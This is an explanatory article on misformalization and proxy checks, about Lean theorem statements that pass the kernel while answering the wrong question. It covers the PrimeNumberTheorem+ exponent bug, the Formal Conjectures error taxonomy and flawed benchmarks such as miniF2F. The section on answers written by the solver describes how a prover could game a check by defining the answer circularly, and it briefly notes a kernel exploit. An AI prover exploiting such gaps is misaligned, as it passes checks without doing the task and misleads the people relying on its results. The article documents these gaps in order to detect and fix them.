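# When a verified answer is not an answer to the question asked: misformalization and proxy checks in science

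## What does it mean to pass every check and answer the wrong question?

Scientists, programmers and mathematicians often judge a result against a specification written in advance, such as a theorem stated in a formal language, a set of tests for a program, or a laboratory measurement with a pass mark. The specification stands in for the intended question, which is what the people who posed the problem want to know, including any conventions they left unstated. A specification is faithful if it means the same thing as the intended question. If it is unfaithful, an output can satisfy it completely without answering that question. In formal mathematics, this fault is called misformalization. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and academic collaborators about a public collection of 7,559 formal problem statements, defines it as a formal statement that "does not faithfully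 capture the intended mathematical statement".

### A lemma with the wrong exponent

A small case from January 2026 illustrates most of the problem. In the collaborative project PrimeNumberTheorem+, members translate results about prime numbers into Lean, a proof assistant in which people write statements and proofs as code and a computer checks them. One part of the project concerned $L_n$, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to $n$. $L_n$ has many divisors, and somebody had asked whether it is always "highly abundant", meaning that its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. The project's written plan, Prime Number Theorem And's *Tertiary explicit estimates*, gives a proof that $L_n$ is never highly abundant when $n$ is at least $89693^2$ (about eight billion).

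The proof takes three primes $p_1,p_2,p_3$ just above $\sqrt n$ and three more, $q_1,q_2,q_3$, just below $n$. It swaps the $q$'s out of $L_n$ for a multiple of the $p$'s and so builds a smaller number whose divisor sum is at least as large. The swap costs a factor that has to stay very close to 1, and one lemma bounds that factor from below:

$$1-\frac{4p_1p_2p_3}{q_1q_2q_3}\;\ge\;1-\frac{4\left(1+1/\log^3\sqrt n\right)^{12}}{n^{3/2}}$$

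The exponent is easy to see. The $p$'s multiply to roughly $n^{3/2}$ and the $q$'s to roughly $n^3$, so the ratio is about $1/n^{3/2}$.

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, drafted the Lean version. In Lean, `3/2` can mean division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder and gives 1. The draft used this division in several places, so $n^{3/2}$ became $n^1$. *Formal Conjectures* gives another example, in which `1/2*2` equals 0 in the natural numbers and 1 in the rationals.

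The times here come from the chat thread *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (Tao, 2026). Terence Tao, the mathematician handing out the project's tasks, posted this one at 22:08 on 9 January. At 22:38 another member, Alex Kontorovich, reported that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, had solved it. By 23:01 Tao had approved the proof. In between, the members discussed how to label AI-written proofs and whether to tidy up their code. The next evening, in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) told the project that the lemma was misformalized. He had approved a repair, which removed the proof, and opened a new task for the inequality he had meant. He attributed the error to his own review. The draft had typechecked, meaning that Lean had found every expression well formed, and it "looked" right.

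### What the kernel checks

The case has four linked parts: the intended question (the bound required for the argument about $L_n$), the specification (the Lean statement), the check (whether Lean accepts a proof) and the output (the proof AlphaProof found).

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each one. Statements usually draw on Mathlib, a shared, community-reviewed library of definitions and theorems, so authors don't have to define basic concepts such as prime numbers themselves. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the file will still compile. *Formal Conjectures* counts a solution as correct only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms (assumptions taken without proof) beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rules out `sorry`, which Lean treats as an additional axiom.

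This is a severe test of a proof. It has loopholes (*Formal Conjectures* mentions one kernel exploit, since fixed, and runs extra tools to catch proofs that tamper with the definitions around them), but they are rare enough that mathematicians treat the kernel's verdict as close to final. The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so it accepts a valid proof of a lemma with $n^1$ just as it would one with $n^{3/2}$. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, says the only guarantee proof assistants can't give is that the formal statement matches what its author had in mind. In the $L_n$ case, a human reading was the only check on that match. Tao also suspects that a human formalizer might have stopped at a lemma that was oddly easy to prove, whereas an automatic tool may carry on.

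### Verification and validation

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier and distinguished verification, which is checking that the output meets the specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification was the right one. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm in 1984 with the questions "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The distinction is at least a few years older, since both terms appear in the title of Boehm (1979), *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*. A 1990s text for NASA's software verification facility, reprinted in *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), adds that verification helps to show whether software is of high quality but does not ensure that it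 is useful.

Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that an engineer who accepts an arbitrary set of specifications and writes a correct program for them has done only part of the job. He described an order-processing project whose programmers did beautiful top-down structured work but spent too little effort deciding what the top was. The finished system was slower and more error-prone than the clumsy manual one it replaced. Formal specifications do remove virtually all imprecision and ambiguity, as Boehm noted in the same paper, but a precise specification can still state the wrong problem, as the Lean lemma with $n^1$ did.

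Boehm quotes a 1961 article by W. A. Hosier, who warned against requirements such as that a program shall "satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it". Nobody can demonstrate that a program meets this requirement, although everybody wants it to. To get something checkable, people have to use a narrower condition as a stand-in, and doing so can change the meaning.

The terms "verification" and "validation" are used inconsistently. A committee complained in a National Academies Press report that new terminology from NASA had made its own communication problems worse. In their textbook, Pezzè and Young count any comparison between descriptions at adjacent levels of detail as verification, which would include comparing the Lean lemma with the written lemma it came from. For proof assistants, it is more useful to reserve "verification" for the kernel's check and count everything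 that happens before the formal statement is fixed as validation.

### Two sets of outputs

Among all possible outputs for a problem, let $Q$ be the set that answers the intended question and $S$ the set that passes the check. An output in $S$ but outside $Q$ is a false acceptance, and an output in $Q$ but outside $S$ is a false rejection. The two sets coincide when the specification is faithful and the check is sound.

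Both errors occur in software testing. A test suite is a collection of inputs with their expected results, and a program passes if it produces all of those results. For a sorting routine, $Q$ holds the programs that sort every list. $S$ holds the programs that sort the lists in the suite, including one that only returns stored answers for those lists. A test can also reject programs that sort correctly, for example if it requires the exact wording of an error message. Boehm reports an early measurement of the gap between the two sets. William Howden tried several testing and analysis methods on programs with 28 errors, and the best method, path testing, found 18.

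An assay is a laboratory procedure that measures some property of a sample, such as how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme in a dish. The specification is the assay together with its threshold. If the intended question is whether the compound treats a disease, the enzyme reading is a proxy, meaning a quantity measured in place of the one researchers care about. A compound that blocks the enzyme but never reaches the diseased tissue is in $S$ but not $Q$, while one that treats the disease by another route is in $Q$ but not $S$. Clinical trials also rely on a proxy when they measure a change in blood pressure but the patient wants to avoid a stroke. Unlike proofs, assays are also noisy. The same compound can pass one day and fail the next, so the boundary of $S$ is blurred.

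### When does a proof of the formal statement settle the intended one?

For theorems, it is easier to let $Q$ be the intended statement and $S$ the formal one. A proof of $S$ then answers $Q$ only if $S$ implies $Q$. The lemma about $L_n$ can illustrate each case, because changing its exponent makes it stronger or weaker.

With exponent 1, the formal statement is weaker than the intended one. Dividing by $n$ instead of $n^{3/2}$ gives a smaller lower bound, so the intended bound implies the misread one, but not vice versa. This is what happened if we consider only the exponent and set aside the draft's other misplaced divisions, and AlphaProof's proof was a false acceptance.

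If the draft had said exponent 2, the formal statement would have been stronger than the intended one, so a proof of it would also have proved the intended bound. But no such proof exists, because the ratio of the primes is about $1/n^{3/2}$ and the stronger bound is false. The check would have wrongly rejected a correct proof of the intended lemma.

The statements can also be incomparable, meaning that neither implies the other. Suppose the draft had exponent 1 and also omitted the condition that the $q$'s lie close to $n$. It would then require less precision over a wider range of primes, so neither proving nor disproving it would settle the intended lemma.

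Here "$S$ implies $Q$" should mean that a reader can get from $S$ to $Q$ by a short argument that does not redo the hard part. No such argument leads from the misread lemma to the intended one. The misread lemma implies the intended one only in the trivial sense that, in ordinary logic, any true statement implies any other true statement.

The reverse holds when someone disproves the formal statement $S$. A disproof of $S$ refutes $Q$ only if $Q$ implies $S$, so it refutes $Q$ when $S$ is weaker than $Q$ but not when $S$ is stronger.

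| Formal statement $S$ | A proof of $S$ | A disproof of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to $Q$ | proves $Q$ | refutes $Q$ |
| Stronger than $Q$ | proves $Q$ | leaves $Q$ open |
| Weaker than $Q$ | leaves $Q$ open | refutes $Q$ |
| Incomparable with $Q$ | leaves $Q$ open | leaves $Q$ open |

On the day AlphaProof proved the misread lemma, Aristotle, another AI prover, disproved a different lemma in the same project. This lemma was part of a subproject on splitting the factorial $n!$ into factors. According to it, one construction overshoots the number of times a small prime divides $n!$ by at most $M\log n$, where $M$ is a parameter of the construction. Aristotle's counterexample was $n=9$, $M=9$ and the prime 2. Under the definitions in Prime Number Theorem And, the construction gives nine copies of 8, which contain 27 factors of 2, while $9!$ contains only 7. The overshoot is therefore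 20, which exceeds the bound of $9\log 9$, about 19.8.

Pietro Monticone, who reported the refutation, asked whether to add the condition $M<n$. Tao thought the bound itself was wrong, since a number up to $n$ can contain as many as $\log n/\log 2$ factors of 2, and he added the missing $\log 2$. That raises the allowance in Aristotle's example to about 28.5. Nobody treated the refutation as a discovery about factorials. The larger argument needed only a bound of roughly that size, so the formal statement had been slightly stronger than necessary. Dealing with its disproof took a few hours.

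*Formal Conjectures* states its open yes-or-no questions so that a system can try to prove either the statement or its negation. A statement that is too strong or too weak can therefore produce a misleading success.

### Errors with nothing downstream

Tao called the $L_n$ episode a minor speedbump, and he was right about that case. He expected the error to come to light once somebody tried to use the lemma, and the numbers in the plan support this. The last step of the proof compares two expressions in $1/n$, and it works only if the coefficient of $1/n$ on the larger side is at least about 3.01. With the intended lemma, the coefficient is about 3.37. The misread lemma lowers it by roughly 4.03, to below zero, so the proof would have failed at that step.

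That safeguard works for lemmas because other proofs depend on them. Tao himself said that the project corrects its own errors so long as the final theorems have correct formal statements. But no later proof tests the final theorems, which are the results people announce.

Output-only verification means judging a claim from the released result and its supporting files, without access to the model that produced it. This matters because AI companies now publish results from models they keep private. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Next Web reported in October, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that the model behind OpenAI's mathematics was still unreleased. Outsiders cannot put the question to that model again or see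 what else it tried, but they can run the kernel on the Lean files and read the statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the formal statement already in that public collection and changed only imports, attributes, namespace and notation. Doubters can therefore compare that statement with the official problem text from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize.

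## How does a formal statement come to say something other than what was meant?

A division sign caused the error in the lemma about $L_n$. Other errors come from a bracket, an unwritten convention, or a typo that one author copied from another. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 such errors, and contributors have since corrected all of them in the collection.

Google DeepMind released the collection as open source in May 2025. It holds 1,642 open problems, 2,923 solved problems, and 2,994 supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of definitions. Nearly half the entries come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues by number on a website. Others come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, Wikipedia, and a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green. A typical entry has the problem in ordinary English, a few tags, and a Lean theorem with `sorry` where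 the proof should be.

The classification has three levels, based on where the fault lies, and six types within them. At the translation level, the English is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer translated it incorrectly. At the underspecified level, the English is accurate but leaves something out. At the source level, the English is not what its author intended.

| Level | Type | What went wrong |
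|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | The formalizer misjudged how Lean parses a piece of notation |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer misjudged how Lean represents a type of object or an operation |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer chose a wrong quantifier or connective, or dropped a hypothesis that the source gives |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that specialists take for granted |
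| Source | Reporting | The wording changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a real mathematical error, or clearly isn't what its author meant |

The $L_n$ lemma would count as semantic. Errors further down the levels are harder for a Lean expert from outside the field to fix.

### Mistakes in translation

Erdős 1054 is a syntactic case. List the divisors of a number $m$ in increasing order and add them up one at a time. Let $f(n)$ be the smallest $m$ for which one of these running totals equals $n$. The problem is whether $f(n)/n$ gets arbitrarily large, which mathematicians write as $\limsup f(n)/n=\infty$. The first version had a bracket in the wrong place:

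$$\text{before: }\ \limsup\,\bigl(f(n)/n=\infty\bigr)\qquad\qquad \text{after: }\ \limsup\,\bigl(f(n)/n\bigr)=\infty$$

Lean accepts the version on the left, even though it takes the upper limit of a sequence of equations, because Lean treats each equation as a truth value and ranks false below true. The upper limit is true if the equation holds for infinitely many $n$. The version on the left therefore means that $f(n)/n$ is infinite for infinitely many $n$, which never happens because $f(n)$ is a whole number. The misplaced bracket made the statement stronger than the intended one, and false, so anyone could disprove it without learning anything about divisors.

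Semantic errors are harder to see, because the Lean code looks just like the English. One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are 0. The definition required every one of these coefficients to be odd, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied it. The corrected version applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the degree.

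This error can make a theorem weaker or stronger, depending on where the definition appears. Because no polynomial satisfies the faulty definition, "Every polynomial with odd coefficients has property X" becomes vacuously true, and "Some polynomial with odd coefficients has property X" becomes false.

A similar error occurred in the definition of groups of polynomial growth. Given a finite set of generators, a group has polynomial growth if the number of elements you can reach by multiplying at most $n$ generators together is at most $Cn^d$ for some constants $C$ and $d$. The first Lean version required this bound for every natural number $n$, which in Lean includes 0. At $n=0$ you reach only the identity, so the count is 1, but $C\cdot 0^d$ is 0 unless $d=0$. If $d=0$, Lean takes $0^0$ to be 1, and the bound is the constant $C$ for every $n$, which only a finite group can satisfy. The definition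 therefore covered only finite groups and excluded even the integers, whose count is only $2n+1$. The fix was to require the bound only for $n>0$.

The effect of the faulty definition again depends on the theorem. Mikhail Gromov proved that a finitely generated group with polynomial growth is virtually nilpotent (roughly, not far from commutative), and the converse also holds. Under the faulty definition, the theorem would be a trivial statement about finite groups, and its converse would be false.

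A formalizer can also use a library definition that has the right name but the wrong meaning. Erdős 274 asks whether a group can be split into two or more non-overlapping cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes. The first version used Mathlib's `Partition`, which, when applied to subgroups, requires only that they generate the whole group and lets them share the identity. In arithmetic modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} satisfy this condition, although they overlap at 0 and miss 1 and 5. The condition is neither weaker nor stronger than the intended one.

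A Lean formalization of Erdős 944 was stronger than intended, and false. The problem concerns graphs, which consist of vertices with edges joining some of them, and how many colours a graph needs if neighbouring vertices must differ. The problem is whether, for every $k\ge 4$ and $r\ge 1$, there is a graph that needs exactly $k$ colours and meets a further condition involving $r$. Lean lets an author declare an object once and then automatically attaches it to every theorem that mentions it. The formalizer had declared the set of vertices this way, so the theorem fixed the vertices first and then required suitable graphs on them for every $k$ and $r$. No finite set of vertices works, because a graph never needs more colours than it has vertices and $k$ can be arbitrarily large. The correction lets the vertices depend on $k$ and $r$.

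Other misrepresentations swap one quantity for another. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an AI theorem-proving system on 236 of the collection's open problems and listed the faulty statements they found. Erdős 566 and 567 concern ordinary Ramsey numbers, which measure how many vertices a complete graph needs before every two-colouring of its edges contains certain patterns. The Lean versions used size Ramsey numbers, which count edges and allow graphs that aren't complete. A result about one kind of number doesn't in general settle a question about the other.

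### Mistakes that were already in the English

In Problem 58 on Green's list, $A$ and $B$ are sets of whole numbers between 1 and $N$, each with at least $N^{0.49}$ elements, and the question is whether some sum $a+b$ must be composite. The first Lean version covered every $N\ge 1$. It fails at $N=1$, because $A$ and $B$ can both be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green meant the question for sufficiently large $N$, as his readers would have known. The Lean version is therefore stronger than the problem he posed, and disproving it at $N=1$ doesn't answer his question.

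A similar omission affected a much more famous problem, the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that a smooth four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as the sphere (in the loose sense topologists call homotopy equivalence) must be the sphere. Moalla and colleagues report that their system found a short disproof of the Lean version, which left out the condition that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without this condition, the statement also covers strange spaces that count as smooth manifolds but aren't spheres. Most textbooks build the Hausdorff condition into the word "manifold", so I'd call this an implicit convention, although someone working from a source that spells the condition out would call it a misrepresentation.

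Erdős 918 is an example of a reporting error. The problem is whether there is a graph with $\aleph_2$ vertices that needs $\aleph_2$ colours, even though every part of it with $\aleph_1$ vertices needs at most $\aleph_0$, where $\aleph_0<\aleph_1<\aleph_2$ are the three smallest infinite sizes. Erdős and András Hajnal included the "at most" in 1968, but Erdős dropped it in 1969, and an internal draft for the collection required exactly $\aleph_0$ colours.

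The two words matter because no graph can meet the draft's condition. If $\aleph_0$ colours are enough for $\aleph_1$ vertices, then at least one colour must appear on $\aleph_1$ of them. Those vertices have no edges between them, so they form an induced subgraph (one that keeps every edge between the chosen vertices) of the right size that needs one colour, not $\aleph_0$. AlphaProof found a trivial solution for this induced case. If a subgraph may drop edges, the problem is even easier, because you can drop them all. People commenting on Bloom's website had already found a trivial solution to that version. The draft was too strong, so disproving it leaves the question from 1968 open.

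The types can overlap. Erdős 128 appeared on the website with the word "subgraph", but the problem is trivial unless this means "induced subgraph". *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as an implicit convention but notes that it might be a reporting error, since Erdős had written "induced" in the original paper.

The only example given of a mathematical error is Erdős 728, whose published wording lacked an upper bound and so had a trivial answer. Erdős 978 shows better how formalizing can improve the question itself. The problem is whether, for an irreducible polynomial $f$ with integer coefficients and degree $k$, there are infinitely many $n$ for which $f(n)$ is "$(k-2)$-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power $k-2$ divides it. After several attempts to formalize it, the problem gained the extra hypotheses that $k$ is more than 3 and not a power of two, and that for each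 prime $p$ at least one value of $f$ is not divisible by $p^{k-2}$.

It is easy to see why some of these are necessary. If $k=3$, then $k-2=1$ and $f(n)$ would have to have no prime factors at all, which can happen only finitely often. For the condition on primes, consider

$$f(n)=n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)+8.$$

This polynomial is irreducible and has degree 5, so the question is whether its values are often free of cubes. But the product of five consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 120, so every value of $f$ is a multiple of 8, which is $2^3$, and none is free of cubes. The original wording covered this polynomial, for which the answer is trivially "no", so even a perfect translation into Lean would have contained the same mistake.

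### Theorems that are true of nothing

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is vacuously true, meaning that it is true whatever its conclusion. The classification has no separate type for this because several of the six types can cause it. The definition of odd coefficients causes it whenever it appears as a hypothesis. Natural-number subtraction in Lean can easily cause it too. It stops at 0, so $3-5=0$, and an author who writes "suppose $a-b<0$" to mean that $a$ is less than $b$ has assumed something impossible.

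A solver can prove a vacuous theorem by deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses and then concluding whatever the theorem requires. The kernel accepts the proof because the logic is sound, but the theorem is as weak as a statement can be. Most of the errors above make the statement false, so a prover would find a suspiciously short disproof. A vacuous theorem has no disproof, so the prover's result looks like a success.

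The conclusion of a theorem can be empty too. Moalla and colleagues found an example in a problem they list as Lam–Litt, where an identity between fractions had been rewritten without denominators. The solver could choose a denominator that was zero at the starting point, which made the identity degenerate there. They repaired this weakened statement by requiring the denominator to be nonzero at that point. In Erdős 507, which concerns the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, the Lean version allowed a triangle to use the same point twice. Such a triangle has area zero, so the smallest area was always zero, however the points were arranged, and the statement was about a different quantity from the intended one.

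### The order of "for every" and "there is"

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and a large team finished a formal proof in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The statement appears in Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Give every ball radius 1, let $V$ be the set of their centres, and let $B(0,r)$ be a spherical container of radius $r$. Then

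$$\text{for every } V \text{ there is a } c \text{ such that for every } r\ge 1:\quad |V\cap B(0,r)|\;\le\;\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}}+c\,r^2 .$$

Density is normally defined as a limit as the container grows. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) explains that the team instead counted centres inside a finite container because they wanted a simple statement with no measure theory. Dividing both sides by $r^3$ turns the error term into $c/r$, which goes to zero as $r$ grows, so the usual conjecture follows. The condition $r\ge 1$ is there because a tiny container can still hold one centre. Green's problem 58 and the definition of polynomial growth both went wrong at this kind of edge case.

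In this statement $c$ comes after $V$, so each packing may have its own constant. Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, pointed this out about the book on which the formal proof is based and worked out a constant that works for all packings. Hales cites the value as 24,373 and says it isn't optimal. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe the episode as a mismatch because the intended statement needed a single constant that the formal one didn't supply.

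The earlier papers don't support that reading. Hales and colleagues wrote that a uniform constant exists and that they had formalized only the weaker version. Scharf agrees that the weaker version implies the Kepler conjecture, but she wanted the uniform constant to bound how many balls fit in a container of a given size. The formal statement is useless for that, because a packing of 500 balls satisfies it trivially with $c=500$.

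The weaker version implies the stronger one by a short argument. Take any packing, keep only the centres inside a ball of radius $r$, and fill everything beyond radius $r+2$ with the cannonball arrangement. Repeat this pattern periodically, with the copies far apart. If the ball held more centres than the cannonball arrangement puts within radius $r+2$, the new packing would be denser than the cannonball packing, which the formal theorem rules out. So the count in the ball is at most the cannonball count for radius $r+2$, which exceeds $\pi r^3/\sqrt{18}$ by at most a fixed multiple of $r^2$, whatever the packing. The formal statement is weaker as written but faithful to the conjecture, and a reader who wants the uniform version can derive it without redoing the hard part of the proof.

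The opposite order, in which one answer must fit every case, can make a problem impossible. Green 16 concerns a largest possible size that depends on $N$, but the Lean version required the same number for every $N$. No number satisfies that, so the statement was unprovable. The first version of Erdős 274 had the same defect, and it also used the wrong kind of partition. It required one yes-or-no answer to hold for every group, when the question was whether any suitable group exists. Under its faulty definition, the answer is "yes" for the integers modulo 6 and "no" for the integers modulo 2, so neither answer was provable.

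### Answers that the solver writes

Some problems ask for a number, a set or a function as well as a proof. In *Formal Conjectures*, such a problem has a companion definition for the answer. For "what is the smallest $n$ with property $P$?", the definition is a natural number whose value is left as `sorry`, and the theorem is that this number is the least one with property $P$. The solver fills in both the number and the proof.

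The solver is now writing part of the specification, and can weaken the statement to be proved. Suppose the answer should be 42. The solver could instead define it as "the smallest number with property $P$", and would then have to prove little more than that some number has the property and that the smallest such number equals itself. If the problem is to find a good upper bound for large $N$, the solver can pick an absurdly large bound. The kernel would accept a valid proof of the weakened statement in either case.

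An earlier design for yes-or-no questions allowed the same trick. The theorem was that a proposition $P$ is equivalent to an answer, which the solver was supposed to fill in as "true" or "false". A solver could have filled in $P$ itself and then had to prove only that $P$ is equivalent to $P$. The collection now uses $P$ alone as the theorem, so the solver has no answer to fill in.

For other questions the blank has to stay. Keeping it in a separate definition fixes what type of object the answer is before anyone sees a solution, and shows exactly which part the solver wrote. It doesn't rule out a mathematically meaningless answer. Lean can check that an answer leads to a valid proof, but according to *Formal Conjectures* someone still has to judge whether the answer is meaningful.

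Moalla and colleagues had to deal with this when they scored their system, which could earn credit for disproofs as well as proofs. A solver could therefore also fill in an obviously wrong answer and then refute it. They counted none of these outputs as solutions. Where they could, they fixed the answer in the statement themselves. For example, one problem in quantum theory asks how many "mutually unbiased bases" (ways of measuring a system such that the result of one gives no information about the others) can exist in dimension six. They replaced the blank with 3, the conjectured maximum, so that the solver had a definite claim to prove or disprove. In other cases they let the solver supply an object but added the conditions it had to meet. They left out problems where finding the exact answer was the whole point, because fixing it in advance would have removed the question.

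## How often are formal statements wrong, and in which direction?

Contributors have fixed 291 errors in *Formal Conjectures*. Of these, 140 (48%) are misrepresentations, 103 (35%) are semantic errors, 23 are implicit conventions, 15 are reporting errors, 9 are syntactic errors and 1 is a mathematical error. The misrepresentations, semantic errors and syntactic errors are mistakes in translation, and together they make up about 87% of the total.

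The 291 errors that people have noticed are about 4% of the 7,559 statements in the collection. This isn't much use as an error rate, because it depends on how many people have checked the statements and how carefully.

### A random sample of 100

A better estimate comes from an audit of a frozen set, which the maintainers keep unchanged so that people can compare AI systems on it. They drew 100 statements at random from everything not tagged as an open problem, which gave 50 solved research problems, 34 tests of definitions, 9 basic facts about new definitions and 7 textbook results. After releasing the set, they found 14 unfaithful statements by combining the fixes made to the collection with manual and language-model checks.

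Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning from the intended problems but were still valid and at least as hard. Four were unprovable. Three were weaker than the intended claim, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut.

Only the last three can inflate a solver's score. The four unprovable statements can cause only false rejections, and they cap the possible score at 96%. Proving one of the seven shifted statements takes at least as much work as proving the intended one, so it doesn't inflate the score either. Those seven are riskier for someone who needs the particular theorem, because the audit sorts them by difficulty and not by whether they imply the intended statement.

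The maintainers call 14% a lower bound. They count a statement as unfaithful only if one of their checks caught the error, so they may have missed others. Automated provers can miss such errors too. AlphaProof attempted all 100 statements in twenty runs and disproved none, although four are unprovable.

The sample is also small, so even if the auditors missed nothing, the true rate for this kind of statement could plausibly be from 8% to 22%, and the rate of weakened statements from 1% to 8%.

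We also can't infer much about open problems from the sample. Tests and basic facts make up 43 of the 100 statements, and about 98% of such statements in the collection have a proof, so a false one would rarely remain there. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, their error rate would be 25%. Open problems have no proofs to expose a false statement, so the sample's 14% error rate may well be too low for them.

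### Competition problems that became easier

miniF2F is a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for scoring AI systems) that researchers have used for years to compare provers. It has 488 problems from textbooks and school competitions, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the English and Lean versions of every problem and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements, or over 60%.

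Sixteen statements were unprovable, including one about cube roots. The cube root of −8 is usually taken to be −2, but Mathlib's general power function gives 1 because it follows a convention from complex numbers. The theorem therefore failed for a negative number, as the team proved in Lean.

Far more of the errors made problems easier than harder. The team labels 88 statements "simplified" and 81 "excessively simplified". Typical causes were an extra helpful assumption, a narrower type of number or a missing part of the question. For example, a 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. The Lean version left out the second part.

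Ospanov and colleagues scored the whole process of turning an English problem into a finished proof. An autoformalizer, a program that translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, wrote the statement in Lean. Human experts kept the first translation that compiled and matched the English. A prover then had 32 attempts to prove it, and the team compared the resulting theorem with the original competition problem.

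With the Kimina autoformalizer and the prover Goedel-V2-7B, 77.5% of the 244 test problems ended in a proof that Lean accepted. When the team gave no credit for excessively simplified problems, the score fell to 49.2%. For about 69 problems, then, the kernel had accepted a valid proof of something much easier than the competition set. On the corrected benchmark, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%, so the gap nearly closed. (The paper's abstract reports a rise from 40% to 70% after correction, but the 40% belongs to a different prover. With the same prover, the rise is from 49.2% to 69.7%.)

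The errors also inflated scores overall when provers started from the benchmark's own Lean statements. Goedel-V2 proved 82.0% of the original test statements but 74.2% of the corrected ones. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, solved 26 of the 36 excessively simplified problems in the validation half before correction and 7 after. The unprovable statements had lowered scores. Once the team repaired the 13 in the test half, Goedel-V2 proved 8 of them.

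### Defects that a program can certify

Reading every statement is slow, so Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman wrote programs to search for defects (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026). They ran the programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings.

Most of these findings are warnings. A checker might flag a division because it can't prove that the divisor is nonzero, which matters because Lean defines division by zero to give zero. The statement may still be fine, and a hand-labelled sample of 55 warnings included 13 false alarms. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

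Half of the 398 (199) are axioms in the problem files of a single benchmark, ProverBench, where a solver can simply cite them. In the largest collection, FormalMath, the checkers certified 141 issues among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that their totals aren't error rates, because many of the 13 versions are copies of one another. Two contain the same statements in different packaging, and each adds the same 74 findings to the total.

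Some defects are invisible to these checkers because nothing in the Lean code is suspicious. One miniF2F problem defines a new operation on positive integers, $a*b=a^b+b^a$, and asks for a proof that $2*6=100$. A version released by Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, states only

$$2^6+6^2=100.$$

This is true, and a reader can derive the intended answer from it by substituting 2 and 6 into the definition. But the problem tests only that substitution, and whoever wrote the Lean statement had already done it.

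Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured how such defects affect scores. They took 20 problems with certified defects, all unprovable, and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, another benchmark, repairing weakened statements lowered the pass rates. The two kinds of error move scores in opposite directions and can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark's statements are sound.

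### How faithfully language models translate

Published success rates for autoformalization vary widely, and much of the variation comes from who judged the translations. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check the output of two specialised systems, Herald and Kimina, and compared the experts' verdicts with a language model's. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Kimina and their own formalizer on 300 Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

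| System | Problems | Attempts allowed | Judge | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | miniF2F test | 128 | language model | 97.5% |
| Herald | miniF2F test | 128 | Lean experts | 62.7% |
| Kimina | miniF2F test | 128 | language model | 98.4% |
| Kimina | miniF2F test | 128 | Lean experts | 90.6% |
| Kimina | miniF2F test | 1 | language model | 58.6% |
| Kimina | miniF2F test | 1 | Lean experts | 88.1% |
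| Kimina | miniF2F test, competition wording | 128 | Lean experts | 75.4% |
| Kimina | Omni-MATH | not stated | not stated | 54% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | Omni-MATH | not stated | not stated | 76% |

The language model greatly overrated Herald at 128 attempts and greatly underrated Kimina at one attempt. Part of the gap for Herald may arise because the experts judged only the first translation that compiled, not all 128.

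Kimina's rate falls from about 90% on miniF2F to 54% on the harder Omni-MATH. But a language model gave Kimina only 58.6% on miniF2F, so if a language model also judged the Omni-MATH translations, the harder mathematics may explain little of the drop. The fall to 75.4% is better evidence of what makes translation difficult, because the same kind of judge assessed the same system on both versions of the problems. The version with the lower rate uses the original competition wording, and the translator often has to leave the answer open or include the multiple-choice options. This makes the problems harder to state, although the underlying mathematics is the same.

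Even the experts' figures for Kimina may be too high for unfamiliar problems. When Ospanov and colleagues corrected the benchmark but kept its simpler format, Kimina's one-attempt rate fell from 88.1% to 79.5%, while the rate for o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. They suspect that the specialised systems' training data included the original benchmark.

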